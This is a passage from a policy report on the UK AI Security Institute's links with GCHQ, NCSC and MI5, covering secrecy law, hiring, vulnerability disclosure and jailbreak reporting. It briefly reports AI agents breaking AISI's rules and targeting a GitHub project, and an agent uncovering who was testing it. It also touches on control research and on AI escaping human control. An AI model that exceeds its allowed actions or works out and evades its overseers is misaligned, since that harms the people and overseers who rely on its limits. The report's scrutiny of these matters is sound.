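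4. They check whatever remains against other exemptions, such as section 24 and the one for commercial interests. The developer would probably object to the release of scores for a model it hasn't launched.

Officials can still withhold information that section 23 doesn't cover if another exemption applies. In *Corderoy and Ahmed*, a case about the Attorney General's advice on a British drone strike in Syria, the Upper Tribunal found that section 23 didn't cover some of the legal analysis, which officials could separate from the rest. The requesters still didn't get that analysis, because it was exempt as legal advice on government policy.

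If the researcher complains, the ICO can demand to see the report, but it sometimes accepts a written explanation from a senior official who has read it instead. A minister can also sign a certificate that the information came from GCHQ or relates to it, which is conclusive evidence unless someone appeals successfully. A public interest test applies to section 23 material only once it is a historical record in the national archives, which now means after 20 years.

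If AISI had written the report without NCSC, officials would have had to justify each omission on other grounds, usually by weighing the public interest. Because NCSC was involved, they don't have to do this for its chapter, and possibly not for some of AISI's work.

The law also makes it hard to find out whether an agency was involved. If NCSC's part in a report isn't public, officials may cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives and refuse to say which applies. Sometimes they can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold any information. The Information Commissioner allowed this in *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2022), after someone asked the department about a GCHQ team reported to be working there to advise the prime minister on threats arising from Covid-19. A question about GCHQ staff at AISI could well get the same response. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2018), the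 Commissioner even let the department use section 23 to withhold guidance on how to answer information requests about cyber attacks.

Canada's Access to Information Act is less sweeping, because it applies to CSE and has no blanket exemption for everything that relates to the agency. Under section 15, officials may withhold information if they can reasonably expect its release to harm international affairs, defence or efforts to detect hostile activities. But section 13 generally requires them to withhold what a foreign government gave them in confidence, unless that government consents or has published it. A report that AISI sent to the Canadian government in confidence would therefore normally stay secret in Canada too.

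No ruling on a request for AISI's test results seems to have been published, so it is unclear how much of the institute's work section 23 covers. Departments may have refused requests without anybody appealing. The nearest rulings concern DSIT's other business. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a November decision about the 2024 general election, DSIT first relied on section 24, then released some of the information during the investigation. The Commissioner let it withhold the rest. The following month, ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) backed the department's refusal to release more about ministers' meetings with Amazon, on grounds that included commercial interests. The secrecy in these cases did not depend on a signals agency, though the election request suggests that a complaint can lead a department to release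 some information when it has to defend a section 24 refusal.

### What AISI has released

AISI has probably contributed most to openness by releasing its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the framework it uses to write and run its tests, which handles prompts, long conversations, AI agents and the grading of answers. It has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for isolating agents during tests, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling models that misbehave. In June 2026 it released parts of the wider software its researchers use. Outsiders can check all of this for mistakes and run similar tests, but they can't repeat AISI's private tests without the tasks used in them.

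AISI can also publish quickly. Its findings on Claude Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, even though Anthropic hadn't released it publicly and AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. AISI named the model and gave its scores, which it had been unwilling or unable to do two years earlier for five models it identified only by colour. It had started naming models by November 2024, when it reported on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

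UK AISI took a week to report its own security incident in July 2026. According to Cyber Daily, it disclosed the incident on 4 August, with a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons puts at 35 pages. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the site where its agents had targeted a software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. The report is detailed and unflattering to AISI. But it is weaker evidence of a habit of openness, because GitHub and at least one outside programmer had seen some of the activity, and AISI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet.

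A post from April 2026 is better evidence, because AISI could easily have said nothing. It reported that AISI engineers had put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide who was running the test. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Both biology studies from October 2026 deal with protective measures. AISI has evidently found part of the subject that it can discuss in public, but readers can't learn from the studies how much help a leading chatbot would give someone trying to make a weapon.

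### What the remaining secrecy costs

Outside researchers can't replicate a test without its questions, and publishing the questions would ruin the test. AISI partly makes up for this with a form of preregistration. Before it receives a model, it writes down the experiments, the scoring rules and the sort of claims it expects to make, and seeks feedback from its research directors and outside advisers. This makes it harder for staff to pick a flattering method after seeing the results. But if the plans stay private, nobody else can compare them with what AISI publishes. It could release each plan once it retires the test.

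Selective disclosure is harder to excuse. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can't release every result because many contain sensitive material. That is a fair reason to withhold those results, but it doesn't justify choosing case by case which of the others to publish. A public body can use alarming results to support requests for funding, and reassuring ones to stay on good terms with developers who volunteer their models. There is no sign that AISI has chosen results for either reason. If it listed every released model it had tested, even without scores, readers could see how many results were missing.

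Secrecy also harms public debate. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but that does little to help a hospital choose the safest chatbot or Members of Parliament find out whether a company fixed a dangerous flaw. AISI doesn't certify models as safe, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to publish a ranking of which models give the best instructions for making anthrax. It could still report how many of the serious flaws it found had been fixed, and how long the companies took.

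### Whether the agencies added to the secrecy

AISI has published cyber results model by model, including those from a range whose security design NCSC helped review, and has written publicly about its joint work with the centre. It has published far less on chemical and biological weapons, where its partner is the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. If GCHQ were the main cause of AISI's secrecy, cyber research should be the most secret part of its work, since that is where NCSC is most involved. The public record is instead roughly what one would expect if the danger of the material determined what AISI published.

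The timing also counts against blaming GCHQ for AISI's secrecy. AISI announced its policy of keeping methods confidential and publishing selectively in February 2024, long before a former GCHQ official became its interim director. National security figures were already advising the institute when it announced the policy, so they could have influenced it, but there are obvious reasons for the policy that don't depend on them.

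The comparison between subjects is weakened because it can only include what AISI has published. It would miss the most sensitive cyber findings, such as software flaws that the government chooses not to reveal. NCSC also wants companies to improve their defences, so it has reason to welcome publicity about cyber attacks. It might be less keen to publish a result that embarrassed the government or exposed a method GCHQ uses.

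There is no public case of an agency stopping AISI from releasing something harmless. Section 23 still allows more secrecy than the hazards require, because it treats routine NCSC advice the same as a dangerous secret. AISI could limit the effect by keeping its own results in separate documents from NCSC's contributions. Officials would then find it harder to withhold the results merely because GCHQ took part in the project, and they could still use section 24 to protect anything dangerous.

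## Leaders, staff and security clearances

GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI, and a former GCHQ official later ran the institute for about 11 months. These are the closest known personal links between GCHQ and AISI. Each could have let GCHQ influence the institute, but there is little sign that either changed what AISI studies. Security clearances probably affect the research more, by limiting who can work on biological and chemical risks and who can see the evidence behind some tests.

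### The advisory board and the first staff

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven board members in its first progress report, published in September. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano specialised in alignment. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur.

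The AI Security Institute still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as members in May 2024. Two years later, Bengio was the only member named on its *About* page, so it is unclear whether GCHQ's director still has a seat.

The board could advise but not give orders. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and DSIT's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending. The taskforce's early plans also went well beyond GCHQ's usual concerns. The taskforce hired the security firm Trail of Bits to study cyber risks, and brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Societal harms were therefore still part of the programme at that point, even if Keast-Butler wanted to keep them out.

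Her seat makes GCHQ's influence on AISI harder to test. She took it two months before AISI existed, so there is no earlier period without GCHQ's involvement to compare with what came after.

The taskforce's first researchers mostly came from AI companies, universities and non-profits. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, says AISI also recruits from British intelligence agencies. AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories. It mentions the national security community only as a background of its policy, operations and strategy teams, and gives no numbers. That suggests former intelligence staff are more likely to affect what ministers hear and which problems get priority than how researchers design experiments.

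### Adam Beaumont's appointment

AISI's first director, Oliver Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, and his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, lists AISI among his responsibilities there. Adam Beaumont replaced him as AISI's director in September, so Ilott was now overseeing the institute he had led.

Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. According to the government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he worked on understanding AI threats and on speeding up the responsible use of AI across the intelligence community. He had also led an AI research laboratory and helped manage the response to major terrorist incidents.

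AISI confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said that the choice appeared to "cement" the focus on national security and would probably strengthen AISI's partnerships with intelligence agencies. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) went further, calling it a step towards security and defence and "away from safety". Both were reasonable guesses, but they came within weeks of Beaumont's arrival, when he had had little time to change anything.

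Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted AISI to become "a lasting authority on AI security" that could anticipate threats and help Britain and its partners for decades. He said nobody knows exactly what AI will look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that government should "resist false certainty" and build up evidence. He didn't mention cyber attacks, alignment or bias. A director could run almost any research programme under those aims, so we can't infer much from them.

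He left in August 2026 to return to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. His time at AISI therefore looks rather like a secondment, although it is unclear whether he expected to go back when he took the job. An official who knows he will return to an agency has more reason to stay on good terms with it than one who has left permanently.

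*Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes his successor, Henry de Zoete, as a tech entrepreneur who had advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary and had been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. De Zoete had also helped to set up AISI. If GCHQ had been trying to take over the institute, it probably would not have wanted a former political adviser to replace someone from its own ranks.

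### Did the research change under Beaumont?

Cyber attacks took up a larger share of AISI's research posts during Beaumont's year than in the months before, but so did alignment and control. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that he didn't move the institute away from alignment.

Beaumont may not have chosen the research. Nate Burnikell, who became AISI's chief strategy officer in August 2026, had previously set research strategy as deputy director of its research unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal leaders. *Director AISI* assigned the director policy, national security and operations. *Chief Research Officer* assigned the other leader the "technical vision" and offered a salary of at least £230,000, compared with a maximum of £162,500 for the director. It isn't clear that Beaumont worked under the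 same division of responsibilities, but he worked with experienced research leaders, including Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield.

Beaumont's effect on AISI is hard to isolate because too much else changed at the same time. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had become the prime minister's AI adviser a month before Beaumont arrived, so she gave AISI less of her attention. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. Claude Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 would also have justified more cyber testing under any director.

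Research also takes time, so some of what AISI published in the autumn of 2025 must have begun under Ilott, and work that Beaumont approved may still be coming out under de Zoete.

The period after his departure is no easier to interpret. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the American block on AISI's access to new models began in September 2026 and lasted 17 days. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of that month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A drop in cyber publications that autumn could have come from either event.

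The institute's change in direction may have led to Beaumont's appointment, rather than the other way round. Kyle renamed the institute seven months before Beaumont joined, and AISI had already put cyber misuse in its research agenda. Someone choosing a director for a security institute might well pick a person from GCHQ. A list of projects showing when each started and ended, and who approved it, would be much better evidence than the date a director arrived.

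The June advert for the director's job made the successful candidate responsible for AISI's dealings with the national security community, whatever their background, so replacing Beaumont didn't end those dealings either.

### Who needs a clearance

Everyone who joins AISI has to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a check before employment that the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, says is not a formal clearance. There are five main levels of clearance, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, and three of them matter at AISI:

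- The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) includes a questionnaire and searches of criminal, financial and Security Service (MI5) records.
- The Security Check (SC) lets the holder see information classified as Secret and, occasionally, Top Secret, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *UK security vetting levels explained*.
- Developed Vetting (DV) is the strictest.

The AI Security Institute's two leadership adverts can be compared with four of its adverts for other posts: *Sub Team Lead*, *Misuse Red Team*, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

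| Post | Clearance | Residence or nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of a team testing AI control measures | BPSS; strong preference for people eligible for CTC | Any nationality considered |
| Researcher or engineer testing safeguards against misuse | BPSS; strong preference for people eligible for CTC | Any nationality considered |
| Chief research officer | BPSS, plus any vetting the role needs | Wide range of nationalities |
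| Director | SC | Civil service nationality rules |
| Programme manager for cyber and autonomous systems | SC | Normally five years in Britain |
| Scientist working on biological models | SC, then DV | Normally five years in Britain for SC and about ten for DV |

AISI treats clearance levels above CTC as exceptions. Its chemical and biological team has the strictest requirements, with DV needed for every post, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*. GCHQ is not the obvious partner for that team. Staff who try to break the safeguards on leading chatbots need only the baseline check, even though some of their work concerns cyber attacks. The rules therefore seem to depend more on how dangerous the information is than on how closely a team works with a signals agency. The department responsible for a post decides its clearance level, so GCHQ has no formal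 say over most of AISI's jobs.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives two different residence requirements for Developed Vetting (DV). Its *Careers* page says that DV needs at least ten years of recent UK residence, while Security Check (SC) clearance usually needs at least two. AISI's chemical and biological team asks for only five of the past ten years for DV. A virologist who moved to London six years ago would meet the team's requirement but might not apply after reading the *Careers* page.

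### Hiring from abroad

For most technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, the American who leads the red team, took a job there instead of one in San Francisco. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, which favour British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and settled Europeans.

The chemical and biological team has a much smaller pool of candidates. In early 2025 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserved the job of leading research on specialised biology and chemistry models for British nationals. That April, its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* described DV as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The 2026 advert for a biological models scientist does not require British nationality, but applicants must state whether they are citizens of the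 UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

Clearances make it harder to recruit protein designers, whose subject security officials care about, than alignment researchers. A researcher in Boston who studies AI control could start once her visa and baseline check came through, while one who designs proteins would first have to live in Britain for years. If vetting were pushing alignment research out, one would expect the opposite. The preference for people eligible for CTC could still count against the control researcher, because that check usually requires two years' residence.

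Clearances aren't the only obstacle to hiring, and perhaps not the biggest. Top AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which enforces fair and open competition for government jobs, let AISI skip that competition for some specialist posts. In return, AISI had to interview candidates several times and report on how it used the exception. AISI also usually pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, less than private companies offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless count recruitment among AISI's successes.

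### What uncleared staff can't see

A researcher with only the baseline check can't routinely read Secret material. She may, for example, doubt the threat scenario behind a cyber test when the evidence for it is in a Secret report from NCSC. A colleague with SC can read the report but can't tell her what it says, so she has to accept the scenario or argue against evidence she hasn't seen. The people most likely to be in this position are recent arrivals from abroad, including alignment researchers.

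Cleared staff can reduce this problem by turning secret evidence into a test specification that everyone may read, much as the American nuclear agency did with its list of warning signs for Anthropic. But uncleared staff still have to trust that the specification matches the evidence.

The same difficulty could arise between AISI's two leaders. The director must hold SC, while the advert for the chief research officer lists only the baseline check and whatever vetting the role requires. If the chief research officer had only the baseline check, the director could justify a project with secret reasons that the chief research officer could not examine. This influence would be subtler than an order from GCHQ, and clearing both leaders to the same level would easily prevent it.

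### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a useful comparison because a minister, Peter Kyle, openly pressed it to do more defence work. It began in 2015 with a remit that included health, environmental, defence and security research. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not focus more on defence. In August 2025 the institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work and promised closer relationships with defence and national security bodies "at executive and board level". They said health and environmental work would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of private funders.

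George Williamson became the Turing's chief executive in 2026. He had run HMGCC (His Majesty's Government Communications Centre), which builds specialist tools for national security, defence and law enforcement. HMGCC is a different organisation from GCHQ.

Kyle demanded the change at the Turing, the institute agreed, and a leader with a security background arrived months later. The Turing's dependence on public money is enough to explain this without a scheme by an intelligence agency. Kyle also renamed AISI before Beaumont arrived, and he had even less need of a threat there because AISI was part of his own department. This order of events doesn't rule out private advice from the agencies to Kyle in either case, but it shows that a security appointment can follow a change in direction that ministers have already made.

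Security bodies have more visible power over who does defence research at the Alan Turing Institute. In June 2026 the institute advertised for a researcher to study how AI could help attackers, as part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. Applicants had to be eligible for DV clearance and give their nationality at birth and the town where they were born. Unnamed defence and security partners would check candidates before appointment, and their restrictions could rule someone out because of their birthplace or foreign connections. The salary was £45,505 to £51,465, while technical pay at AISI usually starts at £65,000.

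## The agencies' double task of attack and defence, and who oversees it

GCHQ both breaks into computer systems and helps protect them, so it can gain from a flaw that AISI would want a developer to fix. It has a published process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but the official descriptions cover technology in general and don't mention AI models. There is no known case of GCHQ keeping a model's weakness from its developer, or of AISI helping GCHQ do so. Oversight is a clearer problem, because the parliamentary committee that examines GCHQ's secret work doesn't cover AISI, and those that oversee AISI don't routinely see GCHQ's secrets.

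### Why GCHQ might keep a flaw

Suppose AISI found a prompt that made a popular chatbot reveal what other people had typed into it. AISI would want the developer to fix the flaw at once. If officials in a hostile government used the chatbot, GCHQ could learn a lot by keeping the flaw secret, but British users would stay exposed to anyone else who discovered it.

Flaws that agencies keep secret can also leak. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used methods stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals agency, and cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

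GCHQ first described its "equities process" for making these decisions in November 2018. Tech Monitor set out most of the steps at the time, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* gives an official account. (IPCO is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects how public bodies use surveillance powers.)

1. An analyst at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds a flaw. Officials start from the assumption that telling the maker is in the national interest.
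2. The Equities Technical Panel, made up of specialists from across the intelligence agencies and NCSC, examines it.
3. The Equity Board brings in other departments where necessary. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from NCSC.
4. The Equities Oversight Committee, under NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process is working and considers cases that the board passes up.
5. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then the Foreign Secretary.
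6. Officials review each decision within 12 months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

Officials weigh whether there is a practical way to fix the flaw or limit the damage, how much intelligence they would gain by keeping it secret, and how much harm it could do if left open. In judging the harm, they consider how likely somebody else is to find the flaw and who would suffer. They should keep it secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security.

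SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* pointed out that flaws the NSA shares with GCHQ don't go through the process, and criticised the lack of independent decision-makers. Sean Sullivan, a security adviser at F-Secure, told SecurityWeek that he wanted GCHQ to publish how many flaws it discloses and how many it keeps. Those figures would be a good test of whether disclosure is the default, and GCHQ could publish them without identifying any flaws.

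Some evidence suggests that GCHQ does give up valuable flaws. In 2019 NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, which let an attacker take complete control of some older Windows computers without a password. In *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Weaver (2019) suggested three explanations: GCHQ found the flaw and disclosed it straight away, used it until an enemy learned of it, or caught an enemy using it. He thought all three reflected well on GCHQ. However, only the first would show that GCHQ had given up a flaw it could have kept to itself.

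IPCO inspected the process in 2019 and found that decisions about individual flaws were careful, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time. Keeping ten flaws in hospital software could leave hospitals badly exposed, even if keeping any one of them might be reasonable. IPCO also asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could oversee the process better. Its inspectors sat in on a board meeting and recommended changes, so SecurityWeek had been too pessimistic in predicting that legal limits on IPCO would rule out any active involvement. IPCO's oversight was voluntary at first but has had a statutory basis since December 2022, according to its *The Equities Process*.

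### Whether the process covers AI models

IPCO defines an "equity" as a vulnerability known to GCHQ, and says the process covers vulnerabilities "found in technology". This wording is broad enough to include AI, though some AI weaknesses fit it better than others.

An ordinary programming error in the software that runs a chatbot should be covered, and so should an error that a model finds in somebody else's software. Models may soon find many more of these. GCHQ's director, Keast-Butler, said in May 2026 that the latest AI was rapidly exposing faults in technologies society relies on, as LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* reports.

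A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, is harder to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in machine learning are often hard to pinpoint but can be easy to exploit. If a developer blocks one jailbreak, a slightly different wording may still work. Officials might therefore struggle to say exactly what they would be disclosing, or whether a fix had removed the danger.

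A model's bad tendencies, such as Mythos 5's tendency to treat real people as fictional, fit the usual meaning of "vulnerability" least well, because the model can do harm without an attacker. But an agency could still find it useful to know how to persuade a rival's AI agent to break its own rules.

Read literally, IPCO's definition would make an AISI finding an equity as soon as NCSC heard about it. In practice, AISI tells developers about weak safeguards, and GCHQ has much less to gain from a weakness that the developer is already fixing. But it isn't clear when AISI tells developers about findings that bear on national security. AISI could remove most of this doubt by publicly promising to tell the developer no later than it tells GCHQ.

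### The 2025 work on reporting jailbreaks

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and NCSC published a blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far methods for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. They welcomed programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Professional Security, they drew on NCSC's existing guide to reporting software flaws and AISI's experience judging a public competition to break AI agents.

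The advice was that developers should find and deal with the obvious weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, define what counts as a successful jailbreak, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also lists questions that AISI and NCSC left open: how to judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing where people would use the model, how companies should handle a jailbreak that works on several models, and how public the programmes should be.

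*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no way to report a flaw and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Almost a year after the joint post, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

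The joint post is good evidence that NCSC wants developers to hear about failed safeguards. But it concerns reports from outsiders to companies, and the published accounts of it contain no promise about jailbreaks that GCHQ finds itself. There is a precedent for such a promise in NCSC's website reporting service, where flaws reported by the public are exempt from the equities process, according to SystemTek's *NCSC launches website vulnerability reporting service*. NCSC could extend that exemption to anything AISI finds.

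### The Dual_EC_DRBG case

Critics who worry about a civilian body relying on a signals agency can point to a well-documented American case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that companies and governments around the world use. NIST explained in its account of the case that a 2002 law directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA.

In 2006 NIST adopted a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Encryption uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

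The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number, *r*. It produces its output from *r*Q and its next internal state from *r*P. Anyone who chose the points so that P = *d*Q, and kept *d*, could reconstruct *r*Q from the output, multiply it by *d* to get *r*P, and predict everything the generator would produce next. The generator discards a small part of each output, but a computer can quickly try all the possibilities. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether somebody holds *d*.

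NIST went ahead with Dual_EC_DRBG despite cryptographers' concerns. In 2013 journalists reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the method. That November NIST began a review of how it developed standards, and the following April it withdrew its support for the method. Few products used Dual_EC_DRBG, because experts had long been suspicious of it, but FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) says the news threw NIST's reputation as an independent scientific agency into doubt.

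NIST's outside advisory committee then recruited seven experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Their job was to review NIST's process, not to investigate the NSA. They asked for the drafting records and the agreement between NIST and the NSA. NIST had reviewed the technical work and the drafting process but hadn't held a formal internal investigation.

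NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reported the result in July 2014, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. The committee blamed "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" at NIST for the method's inclusion and did not rule on whether the NSA had planted a backdoor. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the experts said that NIST lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

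The committee said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". To make that possible, it recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve more outside experts, document its decisions openly and ask for changes to the consultation requirement where it was an obstacle. Some people wanted the two bodies to be more separate. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the NSA's double mission a threat to all users, and reported that a congressman, Alan Grayson, had proposed barring the use of defence funds for consultation between the NSA and NIST.

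### How far the precedent applies to AISI

Like NIST, AISI is a civilian body that takes technical advice from an agency with reasons to want some systems left weak. NIST lost outsiders' trust even though the weak product was hardly used and nobody proved sabotage, and the same could happen to AISI.

The likely damage is different because a company that builds a weak standard into its products exposes all its customers, whereas AISI neither writes standards that companies must follow nor certifies models as safe. If GCHQ wanted to exploit a weakness, it would have to persuade AISI not to look for it or not to report it, and the developer or another tester might still find it. No known law requires AISI to consult GCHQ, and AISI's large technical staff should be better able to argue with NCSC about AI than NIST was with the NSA about cryptography.

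But outsiders would find improper influence harder to detect at AISI than at NIST. Dual_EC_DRBG was a published standard, so outside cryptographers could study it and become suspicious. AISI keeps its test questions and some of its threat scenarios private, so nobody outside would notice if a security adviser had persuaded it not to run a test. The committee's advice to NIST also suits AISI, which could record significant advice from NCSC and whether it followed that advice, and let reviewers with clearances read the record.

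### AI Now's objection

Most critics of AISI's security ties say it now focuses too much on security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, worries that governments will not examine AI strictly enough when they want to use it in their own security work.

When AISI was renamed in February 2025, Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, pointed to its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as attackers extracting sensitive training data. But she warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would clear the models before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. That independence is hard to reconcile with AISI's reliance on developers for access to their models.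 The UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth in the same press release as the new name.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West set out the longer argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Governments set strict standards for nuclear systems even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

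Khlaaf and Myers West say that no government has agreed a comparable limit for AI, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set looser standards of their own, which they justify by talk of a race with China and of threats to human existence. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". An engineer who calls a system safe means that it won't harm the people and things around it, while AI researchers often mean that a model behaves as its makers intend. If an army bought a model to sort satellite images, a good score for refusing dangerous requests wouldn't show how often the model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher.

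The paper is mainly about the United States and military AI, and Khlaaf was warning about what AISI might do. AISI isn't known to have cleared a model for military use, and its reports on models have often been unflattering. The paper's doubts about what AI can do are also less convincing now, at least for cyber attacks, because models have since taken over AISI's hardest test network. The paper's case for strict scrutiny has held up better. The models that broke AISI's rules in July 2026 were highly capable, and a defence ministry would need to know both how well such a model performs and how often it ignores its limits.

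AI Now's argument also offers little support to critics who want more alignment research, because AI Now sees much of the talk about existential risk as part of the problem.

### GCHQ as a user of frontier AI

In the May 2026 lecture at Bletchley Park, Keast-Butler said GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence system based on AI agents. The agents would look for threats to critical infrastructure such as airlines and telecoms, and GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. GCHQ was also putting frontier AI "deeper into our operations" to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and find useful items in large amounts of data. Keast-Butler said it was doing this responsibly and ethically, but gave few details.

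If GCHQ is in a hurry to use a model, it might prefer a quick, lenient test. But it also has a strong reason to want thorough tests and well-protected models, because it has to trust the model with secret material. A jailbreak that GCHQ kept to itself might also work on its own systems, unless it could protect its copy of the model separately.

Ian Levy, then NCSC's technical director, gave the best general argument for combining attack and defence when GCHQ published the equities process in 2018. He said that if NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but NCSC would be much less likely to hear about them or influence what was done with them. The same reasoning applies to AISI. Cutting its ties to GCHQ wouldn't stop GCHQ looking for weaknesses in models, and it would give people who want those weaknesses fixed one less way to make their case.

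Levy's argument depends on the defenders winning often enough to matter. NCSC staff chair two of the three bodies in the process, which should help, but NCSC's chief executive works within GCHQ. Outsiders can't tell how often the defenders win without figures on how many flaws GCHQ keeps.

### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

On 13 October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* says MI5 launched it earlier in the year at its headquarters. The centre combines secret and open information to separate real threats from exaggerated ones. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico report, says it brings together expertise from AISI, NCSC and the National Crime Agency. It is meant to stop agencies from giving ministers conflicting assessments, while the government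 decides how to respond. The reports don't make clear whether AISI has sent any staff or only contributes expertise.

AISI could have a lot of influence there, because it probably knows more than a counterterrorism analyst about what models can do. Influence could also run the other way, since a government-wide ranking of AI threats would be an obvious place for AISI to look for its next threat scenario. But MI5 isn't a signals agency, so this would be weak evidence that GCHQ steers AISI, even with NCSC involved.

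McCallum said the misuse of AI he gave most weight to was its potential to help people make biological weapons. He also said the possibility that AI could out-think people deserved serious attention, "including in MI5", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported that a year earlier he had called on MI5, GCHQ and AISI to think about AI systems that might escape human control. These speeches don't show that the agencies fund research on such risks, but they are evidence against the idea that intelligence chiefs care only about hackers and terrorists.

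His description of the wider partnership was more ambiguous. He said that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were working closely with AISI, and that part of the work meant "retaining the capability edge" over Britain's enemies, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). That could mean building better defences or using AI to spy and attack. If AISI helps with spying and attack, its work goes well beyond testing models for danger.

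### Who oversees the joint work

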